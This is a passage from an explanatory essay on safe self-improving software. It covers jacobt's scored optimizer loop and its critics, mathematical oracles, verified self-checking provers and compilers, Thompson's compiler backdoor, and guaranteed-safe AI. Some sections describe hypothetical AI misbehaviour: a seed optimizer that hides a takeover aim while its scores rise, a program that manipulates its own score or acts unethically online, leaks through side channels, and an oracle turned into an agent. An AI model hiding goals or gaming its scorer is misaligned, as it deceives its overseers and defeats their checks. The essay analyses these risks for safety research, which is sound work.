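| Proving a theorem | 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
| Total | 2.10 | 2.87 |
| Charge for length | 3,000 bytes: 0.30 | 12,000 bytes: 1.20 |
| Score | 1.80 / 3 = 0.60 | 1.67 / 3 ≈ 0.56 |

If A arrives first, the loop installs it and later rejects B. Without the penalty for length, B would beat A with a score of 0.96 to A's 0.70, although B is useless on any fourth problem. jacobt included the penalty for this reason.

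If B arrives first, it beats the current optimizer's 0.50 and the loop installs it. The loop then uses B to look for a better optimizer, but B has none among its stored answers, so progress stops until a person submits something like A. Several commenters worried that a process that accepts only immediate gains would get stuck. jacobt replied that the current optimizer would eventually find any better one, by brute force if necessary, but this is true only if the current optimizer contains a brute-force search.

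The loop allows a million steps for its first request and doubles that limit after each failure. The optimizer reads the text of the scorer but not its own source code. So if the design worked, a program could improve itself using a formal statement of the task, without a model of itself, its hardware or physics.

There would be no proof that the optimizer was improving at anything except the training problems. jacobt relied on a principle like Occam's razor, that a short program that does well on many different problems should also do well on new ones. He wasn't sure how large the length penalty should be and suggested using problems held back from training to find out. His sample code sets the penalty, c, at 0.1 per unit of compressed length, so a program with a compressed length of 3,000 would lose 300 points and could not score above zero with fewer than 300 training problems.

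### Why jacobt expected it to stay within limits

The score depends only on marks, steps and length, not on anything outside the computation. Seizing more computers would not raise an optimizer's score, because the scorer gives every candidate the same number of steps.

The loop also installs a candidate only if it scores higher now, so it never sacrifices current performance for later influence. For example, code for persuading the operators to connect the program to the internet would lower the program's score, because it would make the program longer without helping it solve the training problems. One commenter found this the most interesting part of the idea, since an optimizer whose objective covers only its immediate successor has no incentive to cooperate with later descendants. Because the loop can't alter the scorer, no version can lower the standard for the next.

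jacobt illustrated this with a thought experiment. You are locked in a room with a set of problems and get a large reward for each one you solve. One of the problems is to write a program that will replace you. A commenter objected that anyone who cared about future rewards would hide code in the successor to set themselves free. jacobt answered that you will die before the successor runs, and nothing it does can affect your reward, so you have no reason to make it anything but good at the problems.

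That seems right for someone who wants only this reward. But the scorer cannot check what an optimizer wants, or whether it wants anything. An optimizer with different aims could produce the same marks in the same number of steps from code of the same length.

### The score and its substitutes

jacobt had sketched the idea earlier in an argument with another LessWrong user, Dmytry, who thought the optimizer would be unable to pursue the score directly. To score one candidate, a computer has to run it on every training problem. With 1,000 problems and up to a million steps on each, that can take a billion steps. The loop's first request gives the optimizer a million steps for the whole job. It might have to fail ten times before its allowance, by then 1,024 million steps, covered a single full evaluation.

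Chess programs have the same difficulty. The goal is checkmate, but a program usually can't calculate that far ahead. It may instead look for the biggest advantage in pieces seven moves from now, which wins more games than trying to calculate a win when computing time is limited. Dmytry concluded that an optimizer good at designing optimizers would likewise have to aim at some substitute for the score. The framework doesn't determine which substitute, and some might lead the program to act outside the computer.

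jacobt admitted that this was tricky. He suggested allowing more time, or letting the optimizer study the scorer's code to work out what would score well. At worst, he thought, it would fail to find improvements. He did not see how the process would produce an unfriendly AI by itself. Dmytry replied that the framework hinders unwanted goals no more than it hinders self-improvement.

Dmytry was right that the score doesn't determine the optimizer's goal, but this doesn't make a dangerous goal likely. Most substitute goals that help with formally stated problems would presumably also be about those problems. For example, a chess program that seeks an advantage in pieces instead of a win still has a goal about the chessboard.

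*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) later drew the distinction more precisely for machine learning, separating what a system is optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans. By this definition, candidate A is an optimizer and candidate B isn't, however well B scores.

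The penalty for length may favour programs like A, because a program can be short if it searches for good behaviour instead of spelling out the behaviour for each case. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* includes this argument, although, according to its title, the conclusion doesn't hold for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. One of jacobt's commenters similarly thought that general abilities to model things and pursue goals would be easier to build in than a long list of particular behaviours, especially with a penalty for complexity.

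However, search takes time, and jacobt's scorer penalizes that too. At the example's penalty rates, saving 1,000 bytes offsets 100,000 extra steps. If the penalty per step were ten times as large, the same saving would offset only 10,000, and stored rules would compare better with search. The designers can shift this balance by changing the rates, but neither rate depends on which goals a program searches for ways to achieve.

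### Evolution as a scoring loop

Dmytry also compared the framework to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors only for immediate success at surviving and reproducing, yet produced people who build particle colliders. Another commenter made the same point with calculus, which no ape needed. The brain improved through small steps that each helped at the time, and people then used it on new things such as computers. jacobt conceded that there might be some "goal drift", in which programs acquire other goals that happen to make them good at the problems. He didn't know how likely this was, but noted that wanting to solve the problems is a simple goal that also works well.

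The commenter who raised calculus then agreed with jacobt, at least partly. They imagined a medieval peasant who must chop more wood than his neighbours every day or die, and who has a computer with no manual. In theory he could use it to rob a bank and buy his freedom, but he'll almost certainly never learn how, because the first small steps don't help him chop wood. Similarly, an optimizer that gains nothing from simple actions in the real world has no way to practise complicated ones. jacobt said this was essentially his argument.

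The argument is good if the training problems are purely mathematical. Evolution scored animals in the physical world, where every small improvement at handling things could help. But jacobt's list of uses includes folding proteins, testing inventions in a model of physics and finding models that explain past observations. Those problems reward knowledge of the outside world, even if they don't reward action in it. A commenter suggested asking only abstract mathematical questions that reveal little about the world, and restoring the program to its earlier state after each one. This would make the limit firmer but rule out many of the uses that made the oracle attractive.

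*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) proposes a system that knows a great deal about the world but has no concept of itself, and argues that a system that doesn't know it exists can't try to preserve itself. It would learn to predict data from the internet, and people would ask it, for instance, to describe the most likely way for someone to discover a cure for cancer in the next ten years. To improve it, they would ask how scientists might make "this type of system" better, as if it were someone else's. One commenter again drew the comparison with evolution, which has no concept of itself either, yet has filled the Earth with things on which it acts. Another doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether a system would lack a self-model, because knowing that you affect the world helps you predict it.

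### A flaw in the scorer

jacobt himself raised the possibility that the scorer might contain a mistake. Suppose a program gets too high a score whenever it reads memory in a certain pattern. The loop would then favour programs that read memory in that pattern, which is useless but harmless.

The penalty for length could make things worse, because a general rule such as "do whatever makes this variable in the virtual machine a large number" may take less code than instructions for one complicated pattern. A program that follows the general rule could look for other ways to change the variable. If such a program were 200 bytes long and gave itself full marks on all three training problems in 1,000 steps each, it would score about 0.99, far ahead of candidate A. Real self-modifying agents have since manipulated their scores in experiments.

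In the worst case jacobt could think of, the program could change the variable only by doing something unethical on the internet. He thought this unlikely, since a program able to reach the internet could probably just overwrite the variable. He still recommended disconnecting the computer from the internet, physically if possible, until it had produced its answer. This is sensible, but it makes safety depend on the disconnection rather than on the formal score. The answer still leaves the machine, and jacobt again trusts it because the loop is short-sighted.

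Scorers can also fail in more ordinary ways. In jacobt's example, the task is to choose some of the numbers 4, 5, −3, −5, −6 and 9 so that they add up to zero. His code adds up the numbers in the answer without checking for repeats, so it gives full marks for using −3 three times and 9 once. This does no harm here, because 5 and −5 are a proper solution. If the only numbers were 3 and −2, there would be no proper solution, but the code would accept 3, 3, −2, −2, −2.

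### What the first optimizer brings with it

The loop needs a capable optimizer to start with. One commenter asked what would happen if that optimizer were a crude simulation of a human brain that wanted to take over the world and knew how the experiment worked. Dmytry had described how such a program could behave. It would solve the training problems badly at first. Each time it had to produce a better optimizer, it would return a copy of itself that did slightly better. The team would celebrate the rising scores, but every replacement would keep the hidden aim.

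jacobt agreed that this would be terrible. He wanted programmers to write the first optimizer in good faith, without any drives related to the outside world, as in most machine learning. The commenter answered that most machine-learning methods could not start such a process, and that anything powerful enough to start it would need a lot of additional scrutiny. This moves much of the safety problem to the one part of the design that jacobt left unspecified.

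The same commenter then proposed a seemingly harmless seed that would use local search, which tries small variations on a method and keeps those that work better. It might use its current method to guess which variations to try. jacobt thought this would be safe because it still wouldn't do anything long-term. The commenter disagreed, arguing that a search that partly directs itself can do odd things, as evolution did, and that a program may solve problems better if it has a good model of mathematics, its available computing resources and the other programs it runs. The commenter expected the system to produce, early on, an optimizer that improves itself while running, so the official replacement step would hardly matter.

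This bypasses much of jacobt's safeguard. The scorer determines whether a program is installed, but it doesn't inspect the code that program writes and runs while working on a problem. The limit on steps still applies, and if each run starts afresh, changes made during one run don't carry over to the next. But within a long run, the program can rewrite itself many times without the scorer rating the new versions.

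Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Dreams of Friendliness* argued that a question-answerer needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose what to learn and how to pick among possible answers, and to become very intelligent it must also choose how to improve its own code. jacobt's fixed score supplies a goal for choosing code improvements at the official replacement step, but leaves the other choices to whatever program the loop has installed.

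### Answers leave the computer

An optimizer designed only to maximize its score can still cause harm through its answers. A critic of the early sketch pointed out that people have to test real products repeatedly, for example to check that they don't cause cancer. jacobt replied that if the program designed hardware that caused cancer and nobody noticed in time, people would probably have invented the same hardware anyway. That is hard to believe if the program is useful because it finds designs people would not have found. A scorer that checks only speed and power consumption won't penalize a design for using a toxic material.

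jacobt considered deliberate misuse the biggest danger. Someone could ask for a cheap and destructive weapon, which is as much an optimization problem as a cheap and efficient chip. He therefore thought the project would have to be private, although inviting the public to submit improvements would be the fastest way to develop the optimizer.

A commenter described how two formally stated problems could turn the oracle into an agent. The user first asks for a good model of real-world observations, then for a plan that achieves a chosen goal in that model. Carrying out the plans automatically would be much more effective than having people review each one, so somebody would be tempted to do it. The commenter concluded that the arrangement would be safe only while one very careful project had a monopoly on the technology.

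The fixed score thus limits which programs the loop installs, but it places no comparable limit on what an installed program computes during a run or on what happens once people use its answers.

### A mathematical oracle that switches itself off

In July 2015 the LessWrong user jimrandomh proposed a stricter version, an oracle that answers only mathematical questions. The post is listed in *Oracle AI*, the forum's index of writing on such systems. Each answer is an object with a required property and a proof that the object has it. The oracle's strength is the probability that it answers, within a set time, a question drawn at random from a chosen collection.

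Suppose the present oracle answers 60% of such questions within a million steps. Its operators could ask for a program and a proof that it answers at least 65% of them within the same limit and then halts. The present oracle returns the program and switches itself off. The new program does nothing until somebody runs it, so the system improves no faster than its operators intend.

Requiring a proof is the main addition to jacobt's design. His scorer measures performance on the training problems, which might not carry over to others, whereas a proof of strength covers every question in the collection. Strength is also defined on an idealised, purely mathematical computer, so tampering with a real chip cannot increase it.

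As with the folder program, Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because strength depends only on which answers a proof verifier accepts. Finding the proofs may still be very hard. With 1,000 questions, the oracle can run the new program on each one and use the record as a proof. If there are too many questions to try, it needs a general argument about how often the new program succeeds, and programs that rely on rules of thumb rarely allow one.

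jimrandomh conceded that the design was no guarantee. A successor that probes its surroundings for weaknesses gains no strength by doing so, but it might be easier to find than one that doesn't, if probing follows from the same general principles that make it good at mathematics. He suggested giving more credit for early answers, so that a program would have less reason to use spare time for anything else. He also accepted that someone could easily misuse a very powerful version by asking it for a mathematical object that happens to be a dangerous agent.

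*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue between Alice and Bob, describes a much narrower output channel. The AI may only prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof and outputs a single bit, 1 for valid or 0 for invalid, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, is provable, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. jacobt's oracle is more useful because it can return a whole program or chip design, but this also gives it far more ways to affect the world than a single bit does.

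A commenter on jimrandomh's proposal expected people to have weaker proof-finding programs before anyone built a powerful oracle. People could use the weaker programs to make provably secure operating-system kernels, compilers and sandboxes. A powerful oracle running on those systems would then need a hardware fault to get out.

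## Proof checkers and compilers that are verified and process themselves

Some of the software that jimrandomh's commenter hoped for already exists, including proof checkers and compilers that can work on themselves. Proof checkers are programs, so one can check proofs about another, including its own replacement. A compiler translates programs into instructions that a processor can run, and those programs can include the compiler itself.

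### Milawa: replacing a proof checker with a stronger one

Engineers use theorem provers to check proofs about processors and software that are far too long for people to read. A useful prover contains a lot of code for finding proofs and keeping them short, and a mistake in that code might let it accept a false statement. To address this, Jared Davis built a prover called Milawa at the University of Texas at Austin. He started with a checker simple enough for people to read and judge, and used it to approve a series of more powerful ones. He did not think it was enough to have a prover check itself. Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, compares that to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" Myreen and Davis (2011), in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover*, put the simple checker at 800 lines of code and the full prover at 100,000.

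The simple checker, Level 1, accepts only the most basic steps of logic. It has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A", for example, so a proof has to take a detour:

1. A or B. This is given.
2. Not-A or A. Level 1 accepts this for any statement A.
3. B or A. This follows by a rule called cut, which takes "A or B" and "not-A or C" and gives "B or C". Here C is A.

Level 2 accepts the swap as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe how Milawa installs it. The user first has to prove a statement called the fidelity claim:

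> For every proof that the new checker accepts, there is a Level 1 proof with the same conclusion.

For the swap, this means showing that one can fill in lines 2 and 3 for any A and B. Level 1 checks the proof of the fidelity claim. A command called *switch* then replaces Level 1 with Level 2, which checks all later proofs, including the one that allows the switch to Level 3. The series ends with Level 11, which can apply a sequence of proof strategies in one step.

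Moore, in *Milawa*, points out that nobody has to write out the Level 1 proof of a formula that the full prover accepts, because Davis has proved that it exists. Writing it out is often impossible in practice. Davis and Myreen took one moderately difficult theorem, about the part of Milawa that calculates values, and had the system build a proof of it for each level. Some of the results are below, with sizes in millions of conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data:

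| Level | Size of proof | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not completed, with over 25 GB of memory allocated | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 4 | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 9 | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | 27 | 163 |

Checking takes almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. A new level can still be slower than the one before it, as Level 5 is, because the fidelity claim doesn't cover speed. As Davis and Myreen note, a checker that accepts no proofs would be perfectly safe to install, so people still have to judge whether a change is worth making. Davis chose what to add at each level by studying which steps made the proofs long.

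### Why Löb's theorem does not stop Milawa

Milawa avoids the obstacle because it never has to prove that whatever Level 1 proves is true. If □P means "there is a Level 1 proof of P", the fidelity claim for a new checker is

> if the new checker accepts a proof of P, then □P.

Milawa's argument concludes □P (P is provable) but does not go on to conclude P. The new checker is only as trustworthy as Level 1, and people must judge how trustworthy Level 1 is.

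Someone who believes that Level 1 proves only true statements can trust the whole series:

1. Level 1 has accepted a proof of Level 2's fidelity claim, so the claim is true. Everything Level 2 accepts therefore has a Level 1 proof.
2. Level 2 has accepted a proof of Level 3's fidelity claim. By step 1, that claim has a Level 1 proof, so it is true as well.
3. The same reasoning applies to Level 4 and to every later level, however many there are.

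No level of Milawa can prove a formula that Level 1 could not prove in principle. The folder program passed on its limit in the same way. Milawa gets better at finding and checking proofs, but the set of theorems it can prove stays fixed.

Davis gave an ordinary mathematical argument that Level 1's logic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. He and Magnus Myreen later proved this by machine, using HOL4, a different prover with a stronger logic. They also proved that the 1,700 lines of code at Milawa's core follow the logic correctly, and that Jitawa, a system they wrote to run this code, executes it correctly on a mathematical model of an x86 processor. The proof about Jitawa matters because the fidelity claim is about a mathematical definition of the new checker, while the computer runs machine code. If the two differed, the checker that Milawa installed might not be the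 one it had proved reliable.

Davis and Myreen's main theorem is that, for every possible input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas. A version that always stopped at once with an error message would also satisfy this theorem, so they ran the whole series of replacements on Jitawa. The run took five days and finished without an error.

The verification of Milawa found two small bugs that many careful readers of the code had missed. Neither seemed to let Milawa prove anything false. Davis and Myreen list what could still be wrong: HOL4, the model of the processor, the operating system, the physical computer, or a definition in the theorem. The work took about four person-years.

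### When the replacement rule can change too

Milawa requires every new checker to accept only theorems that Level 1 could prove. Fallenstein, who had argued in 2013 that proof was needed, worked with Ramana Kumar of the University of Cambridge on a more permissive method. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that purely mathematical work on self-trust would give researchers a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties are.

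*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. In the simple solution, each update must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged or remove it, and must come with a proof that it protects the file until the next replacement. The designers then have to establish only once that the proof checker works and that its conclusions are true.

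If an update may also change the replacement mechanism, each version needs a reason to trust the proofs that later versions will accept. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that supplies such reasons in higher-order logic (HOL), the kind of logic that HOL4 uses. It uses two copies of the logic, an outer one in which people reason and an inner one that the outer one describes. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already proved in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* that the inner copy's rules are sound. The tool takes a statement, shows that it means the same in both copies, and concludes that the statement is true if the inner copy proves it.

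By a theorem of Gödel's, the outer copy needs a stronger assumption than the inner one. Fallenstein and Kumar use strongly inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that one cannot reach them from smaller sizes by the usual operations of set theory. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and the versions it permits protect the file through t updates. The operating system installs v only with a proof that

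> for every t, if there are t inaccessible cardinals, one inside the next, then Safe(t, v).

Trusting this proof requires one extra cardinal, so the current version can conclude Safe(t, v) only if there are t + 1 cardinals. Installing v also counts as an update, so if the current version protects the file until v is installed, it is safe through t + 1 updates given t + 1 cardinals, which is the form the rule requires. The new version can use the same argument about its own successor. In the series of theories that started with T₅, each generation had less trust to pass on. Here that loss is offset, because each act of trust that requires one more cardinal also covers one more update.

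A guarantee for a million updates assumes a million nested cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar cover any number of updates with one assumption, that a still larger infinity called a Mahlo cardinal exists. Set theorists often work with this assumption, but the standard axioms cannot prove it. It seems strange for a file's safety to depend on it, though it affects only whether the proofs deserve trust. In return, the method could allow a new proof checker that proves more than the old one, provided that what it proves is true, whereas Milawa's rule would reject such a checker.

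Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reasoning tool but not the operating system. They next set out to build an agent in Botworld, a simulated world where robots can build, inspect and reprogram one another. The agent was to replace itself with a provably safe agent of the same design. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) reports that this looked possible but harder than they had expected. It estimates four person-years of work, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the software the agent would build on. By then, the project's aim had become to find out how far theorem provers were from making such an agent possible.

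### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers are a more familiar example of software that processes itself. Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who works on verified software, discusses them in his 2026 essay *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*. People have used compilers to improve compilers for decades, mostly without proofs, which is further evidence against the strong claim that self-improving software must work through a formal model of its own changes. Verification adds assurance that the compiler is still correct after it has been changed.

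A compiler is correct if the program it produces always behaves like the program it was given. Suppose a machine-checked proof shows that a compiler C₀ is correct, and C₀ then compiles its own source code.

1. The result, C₁, behaves like the code that C₀ was given. That code describes a correct compiler, so C₁ is a correct compiler.
2. If C₁ compiles its own code, the result, C₂, behaves like C₁, so it is correct too.
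3. If Cₙ is correct, then so is Cₙ₊₁, by the same reasoning.

Every compiler in the series is correct by mathematical induction, so nobody has to write a new proof about compilers for each round. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle because the argument is about what the compilers do, and no compiler has to check a proof.

Very few verified compilers can compile themselves. CompCert, the best known, compiles C, but it is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, so it can't compile its own source code. Chlipala's Fiat Cryptography compiles part of Rocq's language, but that part is too limited to write the compiler in. CakeML can compile itself. Its developers write the compiler as mathematical functions in the proof assistant HOL4, and a tool translates these functions into the CakeML language and proves that the translation behaves the same. The compiler can then compile that translation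 like any other CakeML program.

The theorem proves only that the source and compiled versions of a program agree, so a verified compiler will translate a computer virus as faithfully as any other program.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 how badly self-compilation can go without such a theorem. His lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes how to hide a backdoor in a program, such as the one that checks passwords, so that nobody can find it by reading source code, the text that programmers write.

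1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the password program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
3. The attacker compiles this code and installs the resulting compiler everywhere.
4. The attacker restores the original source code.

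The source code of both programs is now clean, but anyone who recompiles the compiler has to use the installed one, which puts the changes back. Self-compilation preserves the backdoor in every later version, just as it would preserve correctness.

Tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. If the secret password is eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than six years. A proof that the compiler's *machine code* is correct would rule out the attack, because a correct compiler would not produce a program that accepts a password its source code rejects. A proof about the compiler's source code alone would not rule it out, because there is nothing wrong with that source code.

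People who verify machine code have to make sure that other tools don't alter it. Myreen (2019) describes running an earlier verified Lisp system inside a small C program. The team compiled that program with gcc, an unverified compiler, and then inspected the bytes of the result to check that gcc hadn't changed the verified code.

The attack could also target the proof checker, which is also a compiled program. A compromised checker might accept a false proof that a compromised compiler is correct. Davis's remedy was to check Milawa's proofs on several computers and Lisp systems. He recommended machines of different designs, made in different factories, since they are less likely to share a fault.

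### A compiler that has to search

The induction allows any number of rounds, but ordinary self-compilation stops improving the compiler after the first round. Suppose a compiler's output depends only on the source code it receives, and that source code stays the same. C₀ and C₁ behave alike, so they produce the same output when they compile it. C₂ is therefore identical to C₁ and no faster, although C₁ may be much faster than C₀.

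A compiler needs some freedom in choosing its output to keep improving without new source code. It could spend an hour trying different translations of its own code and keep the fastest correct one. If the result takes 20% less time for the same work, it can try 25% more translations in the next hour and may find a faster one. Every translation it considers must behave correctly, so the induction still applies. The gains will presumably shrink, since there is a limit to how fast a given program can run.

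Chlipala proposes a research challenge to build a verified compiler that compiles itself and searches very large numbers of possible programs, using many processors at once. Existing verified compilers search much less, and few use parallel computing the way AI systems do. He considers the problem useful in its own right because better compilers reduce the hardware that AI needs. He also thinks it is a safe way to study self-improvement because researchers can define exactly what a correct compiler is.

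But a specification that allows several correct outputs doesn't control how the program chooses among them. Chlipala's example is a company's email server that must show an employee all his messages, in any order. The server could meet this specification and still choose the order based on what is in his boss's inbox. Ten messages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a single list could reveal any number from 1 to 3,628,800 in the boss's mail to someone who knew the code. A compiler that serves many customers could leak one customer's source code in the same way, through its choice among equally correct translations of another customer's program.

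Fixing the order does not close every leak. The server might take slightly longer to answer when the boss has received a certain message. Security researchers use the term side channel for any route by which information escapes other than the answer itself, such as timing or power use. Even if the answer always takes the same time, the server may write to memory at different moments, and another program on the same machine may be able to detect this. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws made public in 2018, let programs extract secrets from traces that the processor's work left in its fast memory.

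A proof that the server gives correct answers doesn't rule out any of this, because its specification describes only the answers. A proof can rule out a side channel only if the specification covers that channel, for example by requiring that the timing of the server's actions not depend on the secret. Researchers have proved properties like this for real compilers and hardware, but someone first has to think of the channel.

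### Choosing from a menu

Chlipala proposes giving the system a list of acceptable behaviours and letting it choose one, so that it "gets to surprise us exactly once". Each behaviour is deterministic, so it fixes what the system does in every situation. For the email server, the list might be "newest first", "alphabetical by sender" and "largest first". The server can choose whichever order is fastest to produce, but it cannot then vary that order according to the boss's mail.

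The choice can still reveal a little information. If the menu has eight entries and the server bases its choice on a secret, the choice reveals up to three bits. This matters more for a self-improving compiler, which may choose again in every round. A thousand rounds could reveal 3,000 bits, enough for a few hundred characters of text. Chlipala's own work on compilers avoids this by requiring each run of the compiler to choose one deterministic behaviour without using secret information. A self-improving compiler would have to keep meeting that requirement in every round, as well as remaining correct.

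The menu bounds what a system does without requiring its designers to foresee which option it will choose, but its value depends on how well they can tell which behaviours belong on it. Chlipala suggests that a system might one day choose among ways of designing factories, all of which respect human rights. Anyone can check that sorting an email list by "newest first" doesn't involve the boss's inbox, but nobody has a formal definition of respecting human rights to check a factory design against.

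In slides on formal methods and AI, Kumar (2017) called proofs for AI premature because it was still unclear what to specify, although he thought highly reliable systems would eventually need a formal argument. Milawa and CakeML avoid this difficulty because people invented the logic Milawa checks and the language CakeML compiles, and wrote exact rules for both.

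## Verifying an AI system against a mathematical model of the physical world

An AI system that runs a power grid or designs drugs acts on the physical world, which people did not invent, unlike the formal languages that proof checkers and compilers work on. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless want such systems to come with mathematical guarantees about their physical effects.

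They argue that tests can find failures but cannot show that there are none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers did this with calculations, safety margins and tests of materials, so the comparison supports models in general more than it supports proofs.

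### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues add three components to an AI system:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

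The world model must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, but it need not be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models on a scale that starts at level 0, where there is none. At level 1 the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, at level 3 human experts have audited all of it, and at level 4 someone has proved that it is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 also uses no model, but requires the specification to hold in every possible world. One system can combine levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

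One suggestion is to model people by allowing a range of behaviour instead of predicting what they will do. The model for a self-driving car might let a pedestrian step in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe in every case. To meet that standard, the car might have to drive very slowly past every crowded pavement.

They also require a safety specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more. "As many digits of pi as possible" would not qualify. This rule applies to the specification, not to the goal the AI pursues.

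### A tank of water that must stay below 80 degrees

Suppose a program controls an electric heater in a tank of water that must never get hotter than 80°C. It reads a thermometer once a minute and turns the heater on for the next minute only if the reading is 78 or lower. The world model makes these assumptions:

- The tank holds at least 100 litres of water, evenly mixed.
- The heater delivers at most 7 kilowatts, which warms 100 litres by 1 degree a minute.
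- The thermometer is never wrong by more than 0.5 degrees.
- The water does not warm up while the heater is off.
- The heater obeys at once, and the computer runs the program correctly every minute.
- The water starts at 79.5 degrees or below.

The last assumption is also the invariant. If the reading is 78 or lower, the water is at most 78.5 degrees, and a minute of heating warms it to at most 79.5. If the reading is higher than 78, the heater stays off and the water gets no warmer. So the water never goes above 79.5 degrees.

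Now suppose a leak leaves only 40 litres in the tank. The heater then warms the water by 2.5 degrees a minute, which can take it from 78.5 degrees to 81. The proof contains no mistake, but it no longer applies to this tank.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup that can bring the system to a safe state. If the assumptions about the tank are true, one reading can exceed the previous one by at most 2 degrees: 1 degree from heating and 0.5 degrees from error in each reading. A jump from 70 to 72.5 shows that something is wrong, and a monitor could cut the power long before the water reached 80. The same monitor would miss a thermometer that always reads 3 degrees too low, because its readings rise at the normal rate even though the water is at 81 degrees when the reading is 78.

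A guarantee can also include doubts about the model. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a program proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

A year has 525,600 minutes, so if ε is one in a million, the tank is safe for a year with a probability of at least 59%. Raising this to 99% would require an ε of about one in 52 million, or roughly one failure of the model per century. Somebody has to estimate ε from experience with tanks, heaters and thermometers, because it can't be derived from the formula.

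### Hardware that runs only proved programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building the checking into hardware. A processor would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met the processor's specification. Similar checks would govern drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA. If terrorists tried to produce a virus, the design software, the processors and the DNA machine would each require a proof of safety before operating.

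An AI may write both the program and the proof, but not the checker. People would have to understand only the specification and the checker. The checker can be short, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention one with 300 lines of code.

They expect that most of the proved programs will not be neural networks, because they consider the workings of networks too messy to verify. A network would learn to do a task, and another tool would turn what it had learned into ordinary code. Tegmark described a toy example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. Software examined a network that had learned to add, then wrote a Python program that used the same method. The researchers then proved that the method works for all numbers, including those the network had never seen. Addition has an exact definition, but nobody has one for recognising a face or giving good medical advice.

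Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling a very capable AI. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. They conclude that, since computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof must have some way to be violated, which a capable AI may find. In principle, listing every state that a finite machine can reach would either reveal a dangerous state or prove that there is none. But a machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so a machine may be safe without anyone ever being able to find a proof of it. The list would also include only states in the machine's description, and a physical machine can fail in ways that its description omits.

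### When the system changes itself

Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware treats a new version of a program like any other program and runs it only if it comes with a proof. The folder program had to make sure that each successor would check the next one. Here the hardware does all the checking, so each proof only has to cover the behaviour of one version. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle because no version has to rely on its successor's proofs. Changes to the rules come under what Tegmark and Omohundro call meta-contracts, which might require a vote first.

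Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI to be produced by any method. If the verifier has to approve every output before it takes effect, a rewritten AI's outputs go through the same check as before. If the verifier instead checks the AI once, before deployment, the guarantee covers only that version. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A system that rewrites itself every hour would need a new check at least that often.

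Suppose the tank's program proposes to change its own rule so that the water stays warmer. The verifier accepts a rule that turns the heater on at readings up to 78.5, because the water is then at most 79 degrees and heats to at most 80. It rejects a rule that allows readings up to 79, because the water could reach 80.5. It checks both changes against the same assumptions and limit, but doesn't check whether warmer water is an improvement.

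One can also leave the program unverified and put a fixed switch between it and the heater that cuts the power whenever the reading is above 78. The original proof then applies to the switch, and the program can be a neural network that rewrites itself every minute by trial and error. The water still stays below 80 degrees, provided that the program cannot alter the switch or make one of the proof's assumptions false. If the program also controls the drain, it can make an assumption false by letting out 60 litres, and the proof then no longer guarantees that limit.

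In this arrangement, a formal model of the tank and the switch keeps a self-improving program within a limit, and the program needs no model of its own changes. A formal model can therefore bound a program even if the program doesn't need one to improve itself.

### Circuits that used what their description left out

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex let a genetic algorithm design a circuit on a chip whose cells can be reconnected by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. It could use only a 10 by 10 block of cells in a corner of the chip and had no clock to time the signal. That made the task hard, because each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second and one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

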